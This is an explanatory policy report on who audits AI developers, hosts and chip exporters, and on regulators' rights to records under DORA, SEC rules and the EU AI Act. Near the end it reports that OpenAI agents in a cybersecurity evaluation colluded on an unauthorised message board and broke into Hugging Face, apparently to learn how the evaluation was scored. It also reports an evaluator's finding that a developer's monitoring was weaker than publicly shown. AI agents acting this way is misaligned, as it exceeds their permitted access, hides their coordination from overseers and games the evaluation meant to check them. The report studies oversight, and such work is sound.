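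Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so a regulator may want to send the second only some of the time. In the model, this works if the regulator sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second, without telling the agent. A second supervisor who knows that the first has lied will demand more than the agent can profitably pay. The scheme fails if the supervisors always know, or never know, who came first. It also requires that the supervisors cannot talk to each other, which would be hard to ensure in a field with few audit firms.

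### A host with one large customer

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a cloud provider that depends on one developer's business. The developer does not need to offer a bribe, because renewing the contract can serve as a hidden payment. Renewal costs the developer little, since it has to rent chips from someone, and it can be worth more than that to the provider.

A penalty of $1 billion might bankrupt a smaller provider, and a larger fine would not further deter a provider that already expects to go bankrupt. Better detection is a more realistic deterrent. If the regulator caught half of all lies, the penalty in that row would fall to $200 million.

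A regulator could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning the auditor who examines a host's records and paying that auditor from a levy on the whole industry. A second team could then repeat some of the checks against evidence the host does not control, such as electricity meters and the customers' own invoices. The regulator cannot assign hosts to developers at random, since a developer needs a host with enough suitable chips.

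The repeat checks would have to come quickly or rely on saved evidence. A factory is usually still emitting smoke ten days after an audit, but by then a training job may have ended and the host may have given the chips to another customer. The regulator could also look for reports that cluster just below a legal threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Some developers may deliberately stay below it, which is legal, so the regulator could use a cluster only to decide where to look first. There may also be too few large jobs to show a pattern.

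### Auditors for AI companies

Recent US laws do more to define who may audit an AI company than to change who chooses the auditor. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes a law that Illinois enacted in July 2026, the first in the US to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The law applies to companies with models trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether the company followed its own safety plan.

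Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, who must be competent and not share a financial interest with it. The Korea Times opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the law creates no licence, register or disciplinary board. Auditors filed false reports under Gujarat's old system even though it had certificates and penalties. Illinois will therefore depend heavily on auditors' concern for their reputation, unless it adds a way to check their work.

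California has begun by regulating the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that two new laws establish a state registry and a framework for independent verification organisations. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register from January 2029, although the governor has since moved some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

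The ten-year rule would make it much easier for a second auditor to repeat the work later. But California does not require AI companies to be audited, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability. A company that volunteers presumably picks its auditor, and has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license competing verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. The strength of that threat depends on how much business the verifier would lose. If a licence brings in $5 million of profit a year and the verifier expects to keep it for ten years, losing it costs $50 million. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, that would deter bribes of up to $5 million, which is small compared with what a leading developer might gain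 from a favourable report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of auditor more directly, recommending standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for a body modelled on the PCAOB to accredit auditors and hold them to account, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports most of this, though it tested repeat measurements by a second team, not general oversight of audit firms.

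### Too few auditors to assign

The strongest practical objection to assigning AI auditors is the shortage of expertise. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year, and they all measured the same few pollutants with standard equipment. According to The Korea Times, accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but still have to work out how to bring in expertise on frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models instead of certifying companies, and many have research relationships with the developers they would audit.

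If only three firms are qualified, a developer would know the possible results of a random draw and could stay on good terms with all three. The regulator would also hesitate to disqualify one, because it would lose a third of its auditors. Yearly assignments would waste the time an auditor spends learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields. With three-year assignments, for example, auditors would start again less often, but they would also have longer to become friendly with the developer.

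A flat fee also has to cover computation. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR, an independent evaluator, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate OpenAI, on credits that OpenAI had paid for. A central pool could buy the credits, so that the auditor would not have to ask the developer for more when a test turned out badly.

### Auditors for exported chips

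It would be easier to find qualified people to check where chips are. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain controlled goods hire an audit firm accredited by BIS. The firm would visit data centres, count servers and inspect a few at random. Large accounting firms and companies that already inspect goods could apply for accreditation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors could also check whether chip exporters investigate their customers properly.

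BIS makes about 1,500 end-user checks a year across all controlled products, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, and BIS would need six to 14 staff to run it.

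At that price, each inspection would cost about $3,000. The estimate seems low for a visit that includes starting servers and checking their identities, but the programme would still be cheap at ten times the cost. The 95% figure also depends on honest inspections. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant arranged a "friendly" auditor, and under Grunewald's proposal the importer would still hire its own inspector. BIS would approve the audit plan and could penalise a firm that did not carry it out, but an auditor could follow the plan and still overlook what it finds.

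BIS could fix this weakness while still using private auditors. It could assign an accredited firm to each importer, collect a set fee and have a different firm repeat a fifth of the inspections without notice. A million chips would require 168 repeat visits a year. At $3,000 each, these would add about $500,000 and bring the total cost to roughly 0.006% of the purchase price. Importers could no longer shop around for a cheaper auditor, which would remove some of the competition that Grunewald expects to produce better methods. BIS could preserve part of that incentive by assigning more work to the firms whose results best match those of the repeat inspections.

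## Rights to inspect outsourced records: EU financial rules and the AI Act

Even an independent auditor can check only the records it has a right to see. When a bank moves its systems to a cloud provider, many of the records that its supervisor used to inspect at the bank move too. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the bank's contract with the provider to give the bank and its supervisor access. The EU's AI Act instead requires certain companies to create records and lets authorities demand them from the company responsible for the AI model or system.

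### What a bank's contract has to contain

DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies when they buy information and communication technology (ICT) services, such as cloud hosting. It sets its strictest terms for services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the company's business.

If an EU insurer depends on a router and an AI model to process claims, its contract with the router must give the insurer, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the router's operations, and the router cannot use its other contracts or its own policies to obstruct these rights. The contract must also name the countries where the router will process and store data, and require the router to notify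 the insurer before changing them.

These duties fall on the insurer. A router that refuses the terms does not itself break DORA, but the insurer cannot lawfully use it for that function. AI developers are in the same position as routers. On July 31, 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities, published a statement on the risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that the statement puts no new legal duties on AI companies, but that they should expect financial customers to ask about their subcontractors, cloud infrastructure and incident reporting.

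The "unrestricted" access has limits. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. The insurance authority EIOPA has also published a question to the supervisors about a possible conflict between this access and a law on the secrecy of communications. A router could meet both concerns by showing the insurer's auditor only the insurer's own entries, but the auditor then could not tell whether the router also kept copies of the insurer's prompts elsewhere.

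Malta's financial regulator reviewed firms' compliance in 2025 and found that some had included only part of the required terms in their contracts with providers, while others had no formal contract at all, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026). A supervisor might therefore have no contractual right to inspect those providers.

### Audits shared between customers

A large cloud company could not host a separate inspection team from every bank it serves. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) therefore allows pooled audits, in which several customers of the same provider inspect it together or appoint someone to inspect it for them. If 50 banks split the cost of a €500,000 audit equally, each would pay €10,000.

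Pooling also means that the customers hire the auditor, whereas for SOC reports the provider usually hires the firm that examines it. The provider in a pooled audit therefore cannot reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. As an exception, DORA lets the smallest financial companies agree to leave the inspection to an independent third party that the provider appoints.

Banks can still use certificates and audit reports supplied by the provider, but they may not rely on these alone "over time". The regulation does not define that phrase, so a bank could probably go several years without doing its own audit. To use the reports, the bank must check that they cover the systems it considers important, that they are not out of date and that the auditor tested whether the main controls worked. It must also have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope. A bank that found a router's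 prompt log missing from the router's SOC report could use that right to ask for the log to be included in the next one.

### Following the work to subcontractors

The insurer's router does not run the model, so a right to inspect only the router would not cover most of the work. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (European Commission, 2025) extends the insurer's rights to the router's subcontractors. Before signing, the insurer must decide whether the router may subcontract a service that supports a critical function. If the insurer allows this, each subcontractor must give the insurer and its supervisor the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the router does.

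The router must be able to identify its subcontractors and must give the insurer enough notice of material changes to assess them. It can make a change only after the insurer has approved it or the notice period has ended without an objection. If the router makes a change despite an objection, the insurer can end the contract.

These rules work for planned changes, but a company cannot give notice of a change it has made by accident. Novita, one of the hosts in the Dragos test, blamed a configuration mistake for sending some requests to MiniMax's own API for more than five months. A bank would have had no reason to ask to inspect MiniMax.

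The supervisors had wanted an article with more detailed rules on monitoring the chain of subcontractors. According to an opinion by the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the Commission had it removed from the draft because it went beyond the mandate in DORA. The final regulation makes the provider monitor its subcontractors and report to the bank, so the bank will depend mostly on the companies in between for information about a company three steps away.

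### Direct supervision of cloud companies

Many banks use the same few providers, so a failure at one can affect them all. DORA therefore lets the ESAs designate providers as critical and supervise them directly. Financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026), and about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider.

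The ESAs identify these providers from the registers that every financial company must keep of its contracts for ICT services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the ESAs combined the registers to see which providers the industry depended on most. This is a rare case of a regulator overcoming split custody by collecting the same kind of record from thousands of companies.

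The first list, published on November 18, 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025)). PwC Legal identifies the legal entities for those three as Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list.

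One of the ESAs acts as "Lead Overseer" for each critical provider. It can demand information, examine and copy records in any form, question the provider's representatives, and enter and seal premises. It normally gives notice of an inspection, but not if notice would make the inspection useless. If the provider has not complied after a period of at least 30 days, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

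For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum penalty is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over the six months. A company might prefer to pay that than reveal something more damaging. The penalty applies only to withholding information, obstructing an investigation or failing to report on what the provider has done about a recommendation. Providers do not have to follow the recommendations themselves, but they have 60 days to accept them or explain why not, and the Lead Overseer can publicly name a provider that gives no adequate reason. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, which could cost a cloud company far more than the penalty.

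These powers are much weaker outside the EU. A critical provider from a non-EU country must have an EU subsidiary, and the Lead Overseer has to start there. To inspect a data centre in Virginia, it would need the provider's consent, and the relevant US authority would have to be notified and not object. Even then, it could not seal rooms or records. If the provider refuses, the Lead Overseer has to reach its conclusions from the other information it has. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

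Agreements with foreign authorities could make inspections easier, but the ESAs must first confirm that the foreign authority protects confidential information as strictly as EU law requires. In September 2026, EIOPA's oversight page listed such assessments only for two UK regulators, and none for the US, where the three largest cloud companies are based.

The supervisors have not announced any penalties, and the same page listed no findings. DORA generally requires the Lead Overseer to publish penalties, so there have probably been none. The lack of published findings is much weaker evidence that there were none, because recommendations normally go only to the provider and national supervisors. By the end of 2025, the supervisors had begun drafting plans for 2026 and setting up an examination team for each provider, with the banking authority as Lead Overseer for all 19, according to PwC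 Legal (2026). The European Central Bank's priorities for 2027 to 2029 also include reviewing banks' dependence on cloud companies and extending its inspections of how banks manage their providers, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.

### A promise made directly to the regulator

US securities law treats brokers' records differently. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an outside company that keeps a broker's required records must file a signed promise with the SEC. In the traditional version, the company agrees to let the SEC examine the records and to supply complete, current copies promptly. The SEC can hold the company to this promise without relying on the broker's contract.

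Cloud companies were reluctant to sign. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that the broker often controls access to records in the cloud, so the cloud company could not be sure of keeping the promise. If a broker encrypts its files and keeps the key, for example, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable data.

The SEC added an alternative in 2022. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) says the cloud company can instead promise not to obstruct the SEC from examining or downloading the records, and to help it do so as far as the company is able. This option is available only if the broker can open the records without asking the company to decrypt or transfer them, or for any other help. Otherwise, the company must make the traditional promise.

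For AI services, the alternative would work for Bedrock's invocation log, which is in storage that the customer controls, but not for the abuse-monitoring log that AWS keeps, because customers cannot open it. To access the abuse-monitoring log, a regulator would need something closer to the traditional promise.

The rule also requires a broker to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and can recreate the original. DORA's access rules contain no comparably specific requirement for prompt logs. A supervisor with full rights to inspect a host could therefore find that routine deletion had already removed the prompts.

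### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. Most duties under both sets of rules fall on the "provider", meaning the company that puts the system or model on the market under its own name, so a company that only rents out the computers is not a provider.

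| Article | Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | The system's provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use |
| 12 and 19 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system's operation | The system's provider, if it controls them | At least six months |
| 26 | The same logs | The organisation using the system, if it controls them | At least six months |
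| 53 and 54 | Documentation of a general-purpose model, including how the provider trained and tested it | The model's provider; for a provider outside the EU, also its representative in the EU | The provider keeps it up to date; the representative keeps a copy for 10 years |
| 55 | Information on serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | The model's provider | No period given |

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act does not say that the log must contain every prompt and response. As the table shows, the bank and the system's provider must each keep logs only if they control them. If a bank's credit-scoring system sends requests to a model on someone else's cloud, and only the cloud company has the log, the bank and the provider may both have no logs to keep. The provider could prevent this by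 requiring the cloud company to hand over the logs, and Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

The documentation of a general-purpose model must include the amount of computation used to train it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that this threshold ignores computation used after training, although a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it uses much more computation on each answer. The usage records that would show this extra computation are not on the Act's list of documents for general-purpose models.

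The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before those dates, the Act does not require anyone to keep the logs in the table. The documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

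### When authorities can look inside a model

For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities access to the documentation and to the training and testing data, including through an API. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the Commission, which exercises it through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the required documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or other technical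 means, including the source code. The Act leaves the detailed procedure to an implementing act.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information or refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion, six times the maximum penalty under DORA. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026.

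If the Commission suspects that a developer has understated its training computation, the host's bills would be better evidence than the API or the source code. The API will show how capable the model is, and the source code may show how the developer set up the training, but neither shows how many chips ran or for how long. Under Article 91, however, the Commission can demand the bills only from the developer.

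### One model under two laws

Suppose a Californian developer rents 10,000 accelerators in Texas for 90 days and trains a model with 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It licenses the model to a company in Ireland, which serves it from its own machines. A reseller in Germany sells a French bank access to the model, and the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. The bank treats lending as a critical function, and each contract passes on the rights that DORA requires.

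| Record | Who holds it | Financial supervisor, under DORA | Authorities under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, routing and bills | Reseller | Yes, through the bank's contract | No general right, unless the reseller is also the system's provider |
| Prompts, answers and the model that replied | Irish company | Yes, through the reseller's contract, if the company kept them | From December 2027, only logs that the bank or the system's provider controls |
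| Training computation, data and tests | Developer | Probably not | Yes, the Commission can demand them from the developer |
| Chips allocated and hours billed | Texas host | No | Only the copies that the developer has |

The financial supervisor can follow the bank's requests as far as the Irish company. The developer sold that company a finished model and does not process the bank's requests, so it is probably not a subcontractor under DORA. The Texas host has even less connection to those requests. If the host were a critical provider, the Lead Overseer could examine it, but only to assess risks to financial companies, and would need the host's consent to inspect the Texas site.

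Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand the developer's training records, but it has no similar power over the host that could confirm them. If the developer underreported its compute as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would appear to fall below the systemic-risk threshold, and the host in Texas would hold the records showing otherwise. The US draft rule on cloud providers would not help, since it never took effect and covered only foreign customers. The Commission could still ask the developer for its invoices and for permission to confirm them with the host.

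The bank's rights could also fail if the reseller's contract with the Irish company left out the inspection clause. The supervisor could then inspect the reseller's bills but not the logs showing which model answered. The bank would have broken DORA by agreeing to that arrangement, but the supervisor would still have to get the contract changed before it could inspect the logs, and older ones might be gone by then.

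### Access by permission

Outsiders have so far learned more about the leading AI developers from reviews the developers agreed to than from legal rights to inspect their records. METR, an independent evaluator, published several such reviews in 2026. It has no legal power to demand records and depends on the developers for access.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up their own work, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind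 METR's conclusion.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low in July 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, but it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

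METR also investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face's logs could show the break-in but little, if anything, of what the agents had written to one another beforehand, so an investigator needed OpenAI's cooperation to see those messages.

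Anthropic has serious reasons to keep the redacted evidence from the public, but they apply much less to a regulator bound to secrecy. A description of how a laboratory speeds up its research is valuable to competitors, and publishing it could accelerate the race between them. Examples of failed monitoring could also help someone evade monitoring. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, so the Commission could examine the unredacted evidence without publishing it.

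A company that grants access voluntarily can also limit that access and decline later requests. If METR objects, it can say so publicly or refuse to publish, but it cannot impose a fine. But a developer may disclose more to an evaluator it trusts than to an authority that can punish it.

Two US state laws deal with part of this problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact information for reasons such as trade secrets and security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not cover an evaluator's review, but a similar rule would preserve the evidence behind METR's conclusions in case a court or regulator needed it. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or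 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep an unredacted safety plan while they offered the model and for five years afterward, and to give the state access to it with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.
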